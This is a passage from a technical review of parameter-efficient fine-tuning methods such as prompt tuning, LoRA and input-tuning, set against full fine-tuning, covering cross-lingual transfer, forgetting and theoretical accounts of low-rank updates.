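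With the largest mT5, which has 13 billion weights, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning on English (43.4 against 46.7) but much better on Thai (37.4 against 30.1). It scored higher in 11 of the 17 languages. Distance from English only roughly predicts which method does better, because prompt tuning did much worse on Chinese (31.9 against 40.8) and Hindi (17.9 against 23.1), and its lead was larger on Dutch than on Arabic. Model size also mattered, since prompt tuning did worse in 16 of the 17 languages with the smallest mT5.

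The fully fine-tuned models lost points mainly by switching to English. Given a Russian guide, the largest one wrote in Russian 57.5% of the time, against 84.4% for prompt tuning. At the first saved version, after 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, more than 60% of the characters it produced for Russian and Thai guides were already basic English ones. Prompt tuning caused the same problem, but more slowly.

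A native Vietnamese speaker compared 50 summaries from each method and found the methods about equally good after mentally translating the stray English words. So prompt tuning's four-point lead in Vietnamese came mostly from staying in Vietnamese. In Hindi, some of the prompt-tuned models wrote entire summaries in English, which explains their low average.

Increasing the number of trained vectors from one to ten raised the Thai score by 4.8 points, because the model learned to summarise better, although it also wrote less Thai. Increasing it from ten to a hundred lowered the score. Vu and colleagues also improved fully fine-tuned models, which have no frozen weights, by making 1% of the training mixture unlabelled text in the target language. These models kept to that language more often and scored higher.

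Freezing did not help on tasks where the model does not have to write much. In XQuAD, the model answers questions by copying from a passage. After training in English, the largest mT5 scored 95.0 on English questions with prompt tuning and 95.5 with full fine-tuning, but the gap grew to 4.2 points on Thai and 5.0 on Arabic. A model that copies its answers has little opportunity to lapse into English, so full fine-tuning probably did less harm here.

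Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found a clearer advantage for freezing on a classification task. They used two small versions each of BLOOM and XGLM, another multilingual model, to sort short texts into seven topics. They trained on eight English examples per topic and tested on 30 to 38 languages, depending on the model. They compared training only a soft prompt with training the same soft prompt together with every weight.

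Freezing raised accuracy in most languages, sometimes by a lot. On Telugu, it raised the larger BLOOM model's score from 27.0% to 66.1%. Philippy and colleagues also correlated accuracy with six measures of how far each language is from English, such as differences in grammar or sounds. Freezing weakened the correlation in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and measure, which suggests that the frozen models depended less on similarity to English. The effect was tiny for the larger XGLM model, where the correlation with grammatical distance fell from 0.672 to 0.669.

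In the paper's full results, freezing lowered accuracy on Gujarati, Malayalam, Marathi and Odia with the smaller BLOOM model, and on Japanese, Swahili and Thai with the larger XGLM model. The only other loss was 0.4 points on English. The paper states that freezing lowered accuracy for some languages close to English, but none of these seven languages is.

The comparison may also have put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. With 56 examples, a batch size of 8 and 20 passes, training lasted about 140 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000001 for BLOOM. The weights can't have moved far, and the soft prompt, which had a learning rate of 0.1 in the frozen condition, must have hardly changed. The larger BLOOM model scored 69.4% on English when fully trained and 75.1% when frozen, so full training seems not to have taught it the task well even in the language of the examples, which looks more like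 too little training than forgetting.

LoRA can also help when the language changes. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization*, a 2023 study of Google's PaLM 2 models, reports that LoRA beat full fine-tuning when the target language had few or no training examples, and when there were fewer than 1,000 examples in total. With plenty of data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a larger model and did worse on the smallest one, as measured by overlap with reference summaries.

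### Both shifts for one method

Prompt tuning can lose under one shift and win under the other. In each cell below, the score for prompt tuning comes first and the score for full fine-tuning second:

| | Inputs close to the pretraining text | Inputs further from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Test inputs like the training examples** | Wikipedia questions (SQuAD): 94.8 against 94.9 | Restaurant entries: 64.5 against 68.1 |
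| **Test inputs unlike the training examples** | Textbook questions after SQuAD: 66.8 against 54.3 | Thai summaries after English ones: 37.4 against 30.1 |

The frozen model falls behind as the inputs become less like the pretraining text (top row) and pulls ahead as the test examples become less like the training examples (left column). The result in the bottom right cell is the least certain. Thai was part of mT5's pretraining text, so it is less foreign to mT5 than bracketed fields were to T5, and on XQuAD's Thai questions the result was the opposite. The cells also use different models and scores, so a proper test would run one model through all four, for example by training it on restaurant entries and testing it on hotel entries.

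### What full fine-tuning overwrites

The usual explanation, which Lester and colleagues share, is that full fine-tuning damages a pretrained model's general knowledge of language while fitting the quirks of the training examples. Work outside prompt tuning is consistent with this. *LARGO* (2025) cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can do worse than training only a final layer on top of the frozen model, if the model's internal features were already good.

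This explanation works best for soft prompts. LoRA changes the matrices the model computes with, so whether it protects general abilities has to be tested. Biderman and colleagues found that, after training on code, it did protect them on tests of common sense and school science.

Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, found less protection. They trained three models on 50 million tokens of specialist text, which was mathematics and biomedicine for two of them and scientific papers for Qwen3. Then they measured perplexity on the training domain and on unrelated text, and the average score on four general benchmarks. LoRA had rank 16 and covered every attention and feed-forward matrix. The table shows changes from the original model, so negative numbers are improvements for perplexity and losses for the benchmarks:

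| Model | Method | Perplexity, training domain | Perplexity, unrelated text | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Full | −11.4% | +1.8% | −6.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | LoRA | −10.2% | +4.1% | −2.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Full | −37.7% | −7.7% | −0.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | −36.6% | +19.4% | −0.7 points |
| Falcon3-7B | Full | −16.9% | 0% | −2.6 points |
| Falcon3-7B | LoRA | −16.6% | +3.7% | −4.0 points |

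LoRA learned the new domain almost as well as full fine-tuning, but it did more damage to predictions on unrelated text in all three models. On the benchmarks, LoRA did less harm than full fine-tuning to OLMo-2 and more to Falcon3, and the two can't be told apart on Qwen3. The OLMo-2 figure for full fine-tuning is an average of three very different runs, which lost 1.5, 8.2 and 8.9 points.

The perplexity figures are hard to trust completely. Patil and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning on Qwen3, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and report identical changes for all six, to a tenth of a percent, on scientific text, unrelated text and code. Training runs with learning rates 30 times apart almost never agree so closely, so the sweep may contain an error. The study also promotes a competing method that trains only some late layers, which is another reason for caution.

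Its most useful result for the explanation comes from a control experiment in which Patil and colleagues froze all but the last five of OLMo-2's 32 layers and trained those five with ordinary gradient descent. The benchmark average rose by 0.9 points, and perplexity on mathematics still fell by 8.4%. On Falcon3, training only the last seven of 28 layers lowered the benchmark average by 0.6 points. Freezing most layers completely thus preserved the models' abilities better than making a small correction to every layer. This fits the idea that changes to general features cause the damage, but it suggests that the number of trained parameters is the wrong measure.

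Other work may explain why small corrections can be harmful. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA added new directions to the weight matrices of a smaller model, RoBERTa. These directions were nearly at right angles to the existing ones and caused forgetting. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling also found that LoRA created new directions, mainly in the middle layers, in models trained to tell apart the senses of a word. They found that it often improved results in the training domain at the expense of other domains.

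LoRA did not help Alderete and colleagues' own safety classifiers when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. On the encoder at conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA grew from about 2 points on familiar prompts to 5.8 on a set of artificial attempts to trick a model and 3.3 on prompts from real users. The LoRA classifier also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, against 27.1% for full fine-tuning. Better-chosen learning rates closed the gap on familiar prompts and might narrow the others too.

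### Rank and off-domain performance

If a model forgets because training can change it too freely, higher LoRA ranks should do more harm outside the training domain. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with LoRA at ranks 8 to 128 and with full fine-tuning, on general knowledge, school mathematics and medical questions. LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every rank in four of the six combinations of model and subject. Training lowered Llama's mathematics score from 81.7% to 56.3% with full fine-tuning, and to between 65.4% and 71.1% with LoRA.

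These tests used the same subject for training and testing, so they give little evidence about forgetting in other subjects. For other subjects, Rathore and colleagues compared LoRA only with the original model, training a separate LoRA version on each training set. After training on medical questions, Llama improved from 34.3% to 58.2% on legal questions but fell from 31.2% to 21.0% on a different set of mathematics problems.

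Some of the gains probably have little to do with knowledge. Before training, Qwen scored 11.3% on the medical questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring accepted only exact string matches, so the model was probably answering in the wrong format. After training on school mathematics, it scored 26.6% on the medical questions, and it more likely learned the format than any medicine.

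*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports a sweep over ranks, with tests from both inside and outside the training domain. From rank 16 to rank 64, scores stayed near 43 in-domain and 41.4 out-of-domain. At rank 128, the in-domain score fell by 1.1 points, to 42.1, and the out-of-domain score by 2.5, to 38.9. A larger correction did more harm outside the domain, which fits the explanation, but only at the highest rank. The sweep did not include a fully fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether removing the limit on rank would have lowered scores further.

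## Why a small update may not be enough

Freezing can protect a model when the test inputs differ from the training examples. It is harder to explain why freezing should hurt when the training examples themselves are unlike the pretraining text. Proposed explanations range from tracing one token's path through the layers to theorems about matrices. Most suggest why a small update might fall short, but few connect this to unfamiliar inputs.

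### One token in a frozen model

The model looks up a row of its embedding table for each of the twelve byte tokens in the Odia word ଭାଷା. As an input, a token affects its row only when it appears in the training batch, so the row of a token that was rare in pretraining has had little training. The row for the byte E0 may have had plenty, because E0 also begins characters in Thai, Tamil and Tibetan, but it may still carry little information about the word.

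The early layers then have to combine twelve vectors into one word. In a model trained mostly on English, they may do this badly, because they learned to combine pieces of English words. This step is conjecture, since An and colleagues' final scores show that something goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs, but not in which layer. The first step doesn't apply to their restaurant entries, because "food" and "[" are common tokens with well-trained rows, so any trouble there has to start in the layers that combine them.

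A soft prompt can do little about this in the first layer. Leaving out some detail, the attention step turns the vector *xᵢ* of the token at position *i* into

**x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ**

where each *vⱼ* is computed from the token at position *j* and the weights *aᵢⱼ* add up to 1. A soft prompt adds positions to the sum and leaves *xᵢ* as it was. It also leaves the proportions among the real tokens unchanged. If "food" had twice the weight of "[" before, it still does, although both lose some weight to the prompt. Two rare tokens with nearly identical rows receive nearly identical additions, so the prompt can't help the model tell them apart. From the second layer on, the vectors coming in have changed, and the proportions can change too.

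LoRA acts more directly, because its correction *BA* multiplies the token's own vector. Full fine-tuning can do the same and also change the token's row in the embedding table.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The row of a rare token has had little training | Follows from how gradient descent works |
| The early layers misread unfamiliar tokens or sequences | Conjecture |
| A soft prompt leaves the token's own vector unchanged on entry | Follows from the design of the model |
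| Prompt tuning falls further behind on less familiar inputs | Measured on T5-Large |
| The misreading causes the gap | Conjecture |

In Li and Liang's results, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning on the restaurant data, while trained vectors at the input alone did not. Prefix tuning also works only through attention, so leaving each token's own vector unchanged is not enough to produce the gap. Steering many frozen layers from the input may be harder than steering each layer separately.

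### How much of an update a low rank can keep

The argument against LoRA concerns matrices. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces whose directions are at right angles to one another. The sizes of these pieces are the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank *r* keeps the *r* largest pieces and drops the rest. The squared error is then

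**‖M − Mᵣ‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …**

Suppose full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by an update with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1. The update's squared size is the sum of their squares, 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25. A rank-1 correction can reproduce at most 16/25, or 64%, of that total. Rank 2 can reproduce at most 80%, and rank 3 at most 96%. Dennis and colleagues did this calculation on real weights.

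But full fine-tuning may find only one of several good updates, as Biderman and colleagues noted. Suppose that, on the task, every input to this layer points in the direction that belongs to the smallest singular value. The best rank-1 approximation, which captures 64% of the update's squared size, then has no effect on the outputs. A rank-1 correction made from the smallest piece alone captures only 4% but reproduces the update's whole effect. The share of squared size that a low-rank approximation captures therefore doesn't determine whether LoRA will work.

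The theorem also does not depend on how familiar the text is. It can explain a wider gap on unfamiliar text only if such text needs changes in more directions. That is plausible, but Dennis and colleagues found changes of very high rank on customer-service conversations in plain English.

### Where LoRA puts its changes

LoRA may not use all the rank it is given. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on three English classification tasks, at ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. They measured the stable rank of each update, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The example matrix above has rank 4 but a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.6. As they raised the rank setting, the stable rank grew much more slowly, and past some point, which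 varied with the task and model, accuracy on held-out examples fell.

Full-rank LoRA can represent any weight update, so the Eckart–Young limit on low-rank approximation can't explain why LoRA still fails to approach the full fine-tuning update at that rank. Awofeso and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has trouble finding such updates when it trains two matrices instead of one.

LoRA adds new directions to weight matrices that rank near the top by singular value. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call these intruder dimensions and did not find them after full fine-tuning. One reason may be that LoRA confines its update to a few directions. An update with a squared size of 25 has a singular value of 5 if it all lies in one direction, but 25 singular values of 1 if it is spread evenly over 25 directions. If the original matrix's largest singular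 value is 3, the concentrated update may become the new top direction, while the spread-out one mostly disappears among the existing directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then scaled down the intruder dimensions in models they had already trained. The models got significantly better at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost very little on the new task, so most of the forgetting under LoRA came from these few directions. When the researchers trained on several tasks in sequence, intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA models that had them tended to do worse.

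LoRA's result therefore differs from a compressed copy of what full fine-tuning would have produced, even when the task scores match. It is not yet known whether unfamiliar training text produces more or larger intruder dimensions, but testing this would take fairly little compute.

### Capacity and the value of extra data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, try to prove that PEFT is weaker in general. A later version, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Within or Beyond?*, keeps the main conclusions and extends the tests from 15 datasets to 20. The starting assumption is that every PEFT method amounts to

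**θ = θ₀ + g(Φ)**

where θ₀ stands for the *d* frozen weights and Φ for *k* trained numbers, with *k* much smaller than *d*. The models that PEFT can reach are then a strict subset of those that full fine-tuning can reach, and they take up zero volume in the space of all weights. This is true of LoRA but says little about quality, since a line also has zero area and the best point in a plane may lie on it. Soft prompts don't fit the assumption, because they add input vectors and leave the weights alone.

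The next theorem bounds how far an update can move the model's output. For a stack of *N* layers, the bound is a sum over layers, where layer *j* contributes an amount proportional to the size of its update times (*ML*)ᴺ⁻ʲ. *M* bounds the size of the frozen weights, and *L* bounds how much each layer's activation function can amplify a difference between inputs. The bound depends on the size of the update, not the number of trained parameters, and a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large. It therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the number of trained parameters limits adaptation.

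The conclusion that later layers matter more holds only if *ML* is below 1. If *ML* is 2 and there are 12 layers, the first layer counts 2,048 times as much as the last. That would agree with a separate argument, based on two-layer networks, for tuning the first layer when the inputs change.

According to another theorem, if the singular values of the ideal update shrink exponentially, raising the rank stops helping beyond some critical value. In the updates that Dennis and colleagues measured, the first 128 directions held about 47% of the squared size. If those updates shrink exponentially, reaching 99% would take roughly 900 directions, so the critical rank could be far above the ranks people use.

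The argument about data splits the expected error into two parts:

**Full fine-tuning: A_full + √(d/N)  PEFT: A_PEFT + √(k/N)**

Here *N* is the number of examples, *A* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the formulas leave out constants. An extra example reduces the second part by less for PEFT. Liu and colleagues give the ratio of the gains as *k*/*d*, but their formulas give √(*k*/*d*). A method that trains 1% of the weights would therefore gain a tenth as much from each example, rather than the hundredth that *k*/*d* implies.

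The smaller gain is not a defect in itself, since PEFT gains less because it had less error of this kind to begin with. Full fine-tuning overtakes it when

**N = ((√d − √k) / (A_PEFT − A_full))²**

If unfamiliar inputs doubled the difference between the two *A* terms, full fine-tuning would need only a quarter as much data to overtake the small update. Liu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it is the most direct link between their argument and unfamiliar text. Someone could test it by measuring how much data full fine-tuning needs to overtake the small update on the restaurant entries and on their near-English versions.

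The formulas don't predict actual error rates. With 7 billion weights (*d*) and 1,000 examples (*N*), √(*d*/*N*) is about 2,600, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Full fine-tuning often works well with 1,000 examples, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how easily a model overfits.

Liu and colleagues tested the data argument by training Llama-2-7B on five English classification tasks, with five seeds for each setting. Averaging their accuracies over the five tasks gives:

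| Examples per class | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| 50 | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| 200 | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The order reverses at around 20 examples per class, as the argument predicts, but the differences are small. The one wide gap, at 100 examples, comes from a single LoRA score of 67.6% on sorting news by topic. LoRA scored 91.6% on that task with 50 examples and 90.4% with 200, so the low score looks like a failed run or a misprint. From 5 examples to 200, LoRA gained 6.3 points and full fine-tuning gained 7.6. At rank 8, which Liu and colleagues used in other tests on this model, LoRA trains about 0.3% of the weights, so the square-root formula would predict a gain only about a twentieth of full fine-tuning's.

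Liu and colleagues' tests on harder tasks show wider gaps, but not on the tasks where the familiarity account predicts them. With Llama-2-7B, LoRA at rank 8 scored 85.9% on writing database queries, and full fine-tuning scored 86.6%. On turning sentences about video games into bracketed records, LoRA scored 92.1% and full fine-tuning 94.9%. The gap was widest on school word problems in plain English, where LoRA scored 22.9% and full fine-tuning 30.0%, although LoRA was also adjusting the embedding table in these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to task complexity, which they acknowledge they do not define.

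### A solvable attention layer

Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, analyse a single-layer attention model simple enough to solve mathematically. Its inputs are short sequences of random vectors with *D* numbers each. Pretraining fits a large matrix *Ŵ* using a number of examples proportional to *D*², and rank-1 LoRA then learns a single direction from a number proportional to *D*. In one simulation *D* was 1,000, with 200,000 examples for pretraining and 3,000 for LoRA. The correct outputs come from a true matrix *W*\* and, in the LoRA task, an extra direction that LoRA has to find.

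Pretraining never recovers *W*\* perfectly. For LoRA, the remaining mismatch acts like random noise in the training data, with variance

**Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q**

Δ is the noise in the data itself. The other terms describe two matrices, *S*\* and *Ŝ*, which are scaled versions of *W*\**W*\*ᵀ and *ŴŴ*ᵀ. *Q*₀ is the sum of the squared entries of *S*\*, *Q* is the same sum for *Ŝ*, and *M* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, all divided by *D*². The last three terms therefore have the form *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*² and equal the squared distance between *S*\* and *Ŝ*, divided by *D*².

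This distance is between the products, not between the pretrained and true weights themselves, because the layer uses its weights only through the product. For example, if the weights were single numbers, with a true value of 1 and a pretrained value of −1, they would be 2 apart, but both products would be 1 and the mismatch would add no noise.

With Δ = 0.5, *Q*₀ = 2, *Q* = 1.5 and *M* = 1.2, the effective noise is 0.25 + 2 − 2.4 + 1.5 = 1.35. Perfect pretraining would lower it to 0.25. Multiplying the frozen product by *M*/*Q* = 0.8 requires tuning just one number, but it lowers the noise only to 1.29.

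The theoretical model predicts that as the task diverges from pretraining, LoRA makes larger errors with the same number of examples, or needs more examples to reach the same error. The formula is exact for a simplified, linear form of attention. In simulations with the usual softmax attention, the error rose with the noise in much the same way.

The model does not predict that full fine-tuning would do better on the same small dataset. A rank-1 correction can't fix a mismatch spread over many directions, but Duranthon and colleagues point out that no method could fix it with so few examples, because learning the large matrix takes a number of examples proportional to *D*². Full fine-tuning should therefore do better only as the data grow. This is an inference, since they did not train a fully fine-tuned version, but it fits Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA fell behind on mathematical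 web pages only after billions of tokens.

The theoretical model does not cover strange-looking text, since the inputs for pretraining and LoRA training come from the same random distribution. The closest variant trains LoRA on inputs that the network already saw in pretraining. The effective noise is then always lower, because the network has partly memorised those inputs. This helps LoRA find the right direction, although a network that memorises too much makes larger errors on new inputs.

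### When closer pretraining slows LoRA

Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the correct answer depends only on the input's component along one direction. Pretraining supplies a fraction μ of that direction, and rank-1 LoRA must learn the rest. Its correction is the product of a trained number, which starts near zero, and a trained direction, which starts random. Training uses a fresh batch of examples at every step, so data never run out, and they study how long learning takes.

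For the simplest, linear case, the time LoRA needs before it starts to make real progress is about (τ/2) ln *d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions and

**τ = (1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)) / (2(1 − μ)²)**

| Fraction supplied by pretraining (μ) | Squared error at the start | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 101 |

Better pretraining lowers the initial error but makes LoRA much slower to remove the rest. Each of the two parts of the correction depends on the other to learn, and the signal between them is proportional to 1 − μ, so it is weak when little remains to be learned. The slowdown does limited harm, because a model that starts at an error of 0.01 can reduce it by at most 0.01.

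Nwemadji and colleagues don't analyse full fine-tuning, but in the linear case it is easy to show that gradient descent on the whole vector shrinks the remaining error at the same rate whatever the value of μ. The delay comes from LoRA's product form. LoRA's disadvantage in training time is largest when pretraining is closest to the task, which is the reverse of the claim about unfamiliar inputs.

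The effect depends on the target function and the loss function. With some more complicated target functions, there is a value of μ at which LoRA never starts learning. With a different loss function that rewards agreement in sign and size, the delay in the linear case doesn't depend on μ.

The two theories can both be right, because Duranthon and colleagues predict the error after training on limited data, while Nwemadji and colleagues predict the training time with unlimited data. When the pretrained model is far from the task, LoRA would end up with larger errors in the first theory and start learning sooner in the second. Both theories define distance by the rule the model has to learn, not by how the inputs look.

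Nwemadji and colleagues also ran a test on real images. They pretrained small vision transformers on one set of images, saved versions along the way, and adapted each version to another set with LoRA:

| Pretraining and new task | Saved version | Accuracy on pretraining task | Accuracy on new task after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, then clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Letters, then clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
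| Letters, then clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Objects, then house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Objects, then house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| Objects, then house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

The versions with the most pretraining adapted worst in both cases. The theory offers one explanation, but it assumes that pretraining moved the model towards the new task, and learning to recognise letters may not move a model towards recognising clothing. Longer pretraining may instead have made the frozen layers more specialised in the first set of images, in which case the problem is the distance between the tasks. Varying that distance and fully fine-tuning the model from each saved version would help separate the two explanations.

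## Input-tuning: a trainable module after the embeddings

A soft prompt cannot change the embeddings of the input tokens before they enter the first layer. After their rewriting experiments, An and colleagues proposed input-tuning, which changes these embeddings with a small trainable network between the embedding table and the frozen model. It also keeps the soft prompt.

### How the module works

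The tokenizer and the embedding table work as usual and give each token a vector *x*. The module replaces that vector with

**x′ = x + ReLU(xW₁)W₂**

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A soft prompt of 100 vectors then goes in front of the new vectors, and the frozen model processes the whole sequence. Gradient descent changes only *W*₁, *W*₂ and the soft prompt.

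In a two-dimensional example, *W*₁ is the identity matrix and *W*₂ has rows (0.5, −1) and (0.1, 0.2). For a token at (1, −2), ReLU gives (1, 0), which selects the first row, so the token moves by (0.5, −1) to (1.5, −3). For a token at (−1, 2), ReLU gives (0, 2), which is twice the second row, so the token moves by (0.2, 0.4) to (−0.8, 2.4). The same matrices move the two tokens in different directions. Without ReLU, the module would just multiply every vector by the same fixed matrix.

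*W*₂ starts at zero, so at first *x*′ equals *x* and the frozen model receives the embeddings it was pretrained on. Random values in *W*₂ would distort every input before any training. *W*₁ has to start with random values, because if both matrices were zero, neither would receive a gradient. LoRA initializes its two matrices the same way.

The module processes each token separately. It can stay small because the frozen layers already mix information between positions. In T5-Large, a vector has 1,024 numbers and the module's hidden layer is twice as wide. *W*₁ and *W*₂ therefore have 1,024 × 2,048 entries each, or about 4.2 million together, and the soft prompt adds 0.1 million. The total is about 0.56% of the model's 770 million weights, but 42 times the size of the soft prompt alone.

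Changing the input tokens' vectors can also change how the first layer divides attention among them, whereas a soft prompt leaves their relative weights in that layer fixed. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so if "food" has a score of 1.0 and "[" has 0.3, "food" gets twice the weight of "[". If the module changes the vector of "[" so that its score falls to −1, the ratio rises to more than seven, and the bracket may have little effect on the first layer's output.

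### Results on translation and structured data

On translation into English with T5-Large, input-tuning beat prompt tuning in all three languages but stayed behind full fine-tuning. The table gives test BLEU, the share of the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning that input-tuning closed, and its relative performance:

| Translation from | Prompt tuning | Input-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Gap closed | Relative performance |
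|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 29.6 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 43% | 91.9% |
| German | 24.5 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 33% | 88.2% |
| Romanian | 26.5 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 59% | 91.8% |

Romanian, the weakest of the three languages with prompt tuning, is level with French with input-tuning. This result fits the idea that the module repairs the damage from unfamiliar tokens, but German gained less than French despite being less familiar.

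The amount of data may also explain the Romanian result. An and colleagues found that the remaining gap to full fine-tuning in translation shrank when they used less training data, and Romanian had about a fifth as many sentences as the other two languages. A rough capacity estimate supports this explanation. At 2 bits per trained number, the module and soft prompt could hold about 8.6 million bits. If an English target sentence has 25 tokens at 1 bit each, the Romanian set contains about 10 million bits and the French set about 50 million. Input-tuning may have lacked the capacity to fit the French and German data.

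On the restaurant entries and the logical expressions, input-tuning scored slightly higher on BLEU than full fine-tuning of T5-Large, which prompt tuning had trailed by 3.6 and 4.1 points. Input-tuning also scored higher on NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more credit for rare word sequences. Full fine-tuning scored higher on METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, which count matches with the reference sentences in other ways. The two methods are best regarded as tied on these tasks, and input-tuning is a large improvement on prompt tuning.

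The module may suit structured tasks because their inputs contain few unusual tokens. Giving suitable vectors to "[" and a dozen field names removes most of what makes these inputs unfamiliar to the model. Translating French, by contrast, requires good vectors for thousands of words, many of which change meaning depending on the words around them.

An and colleagues compared input-tuning only with prompt tuning and full fine-tuning, but other frozen-model methods had already done better on the restaurant data. With GPT-2 Large, input-tuning scored 68.2 BLEU and full fine-tuning 68.5. Li and Liang's prefix tuning had reached 70.3. *BiLoRA* (2024), a later paper on a variant of LoRA, lists 70.4 for ordinary LoRA on the same model and data, with 0.77 million trained parameters. If the hidden layer was again twice as wide as the vectors, input-tuning trained more than eight times as many parameters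 as LoRA. The results come from different papers, so small differences in setup could explain part of the two-point deficit. But LoRA and prefix tuning don't modify the embeddings, and they did at least as well on the bracketed inputs.

### Which parts matter

An and colleagues also tried a module with self-attention, which lets each token's new vector depend on its neighbours, but it did worse than the token-by-token module. When they removed the soft prompt, they lost much of the gain, so the module does not replace the prompt.

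The same division of labour shows up in Tang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *ADePT*, who arrived at nearly the same module without citing An and colleagues. Their starting point was *DePT* (2023), a method that shortens the soft prompt and spends the saved parameters on a low-rank matrix of offsets, which it adds to the input embeddings. In DePT the offset depends on a token's position, so the third token always gets the third offset, whatever the token is. Tang and colleagues made the offset a function of the token's vector instead:

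**x′ = x + ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂**

The formula differs from input-tuning's only in its trainable constants *b*₁ and *b*₂, but the hidden layer is much narrower. On T5-Base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, one configuration has 60 prompt vectors and a hidden layer of 19 numbers. It has 76,051 trained numbers in total, compared with 76,800 for a plain soft prompt of 100 vectors.

On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the full method scored 82.0%. Putting all the trained parameters in the module, with no soft prompt, gave 73.4%, and a plain soft prompt of 100 vectors gave 78.8%. When the module's offsets were removed from the full method, its short prompt scored 58.3%, probably because it had learned to work with shifted embeddings. The test set here has only 139 examples, so one answer is worth 0.7 points, but the larger differences amount to a dozen answers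 or more.

On RTE, the offsets from Tang and colleagues' module had an average absolute value of 8.31, compared with 6.07 for the original embeddings and 0.01 for DePT's offsets. The module thus replaced much of what the embedding table supplied, even though its offsets started near zero. Part of each offset may be the constant *b*₂, which is the same for every token.

### The module on ordinary English

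Tang and colleagues' main experiments bear on why input-tuning works, because most of their inputs are ordinary English. Their averages for T5-Base were:

| Tests | Prompt tuning | ADePT | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sentence tasks (GLUE) | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Five harder tasks (from SuperGLUE) | 60.0 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
| Four question-answering sets | 69.4 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
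| Four other English sets | 72.1 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |

The module improved on prompt tuning in every group with slightly fewer trained parameters, so the gain doesn't come from size alone, nor does it depend on unfamiliar inputs. An and colleagues presented input-tuning as a way to adapt unfamiliar inputs to a frozen model, but the module may mostly fix a general weakness of soft prompts, such as their inability to change how the first layer distributes attention among the real tokens. Measuring the gain on each rewritten version of the restaurant entries would help distinguish these explanations. If the module specifically adapts unfamiliar inputs, it should help much more on the French entries than on the near-English ones.

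The leads over LoRA and full fine-tuning in the first two rows are less reliable. Tang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers, and one of the five SuperGLUE tasks has only 28 test examples. One extra correct answer on that task accounts for most of the lead over LoRA in the second row.

LoRA was clearly better on larger models. On six large English data sets with T5-3B, it averaged 80.7, against 79.2 for ADePT and 79.0 for prompt tuning, though it trained about 250 times as many parameters as either. On the Python problems in MBPP, Llama 3 8B solved 49.1% with LoRA, 43.2% with ADePT and 18.3% with prompt tuning. ADePT's hidden layer had a width of one in this test, so apart from adding the same constant to every token, it could only move tokens by different amounts along a single direction.

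DePT solved 42.5% of the same problems with offsets that don't depend on the token they are added to, so most of the improvement over prompt tuning on Llama 3 can't come from giving each token its own better vector. The learning rate for prompt tuning may also have been too low, since Tang and colleagues used 0.001 on this model and at least 0.3 for the soft prompts on T5.

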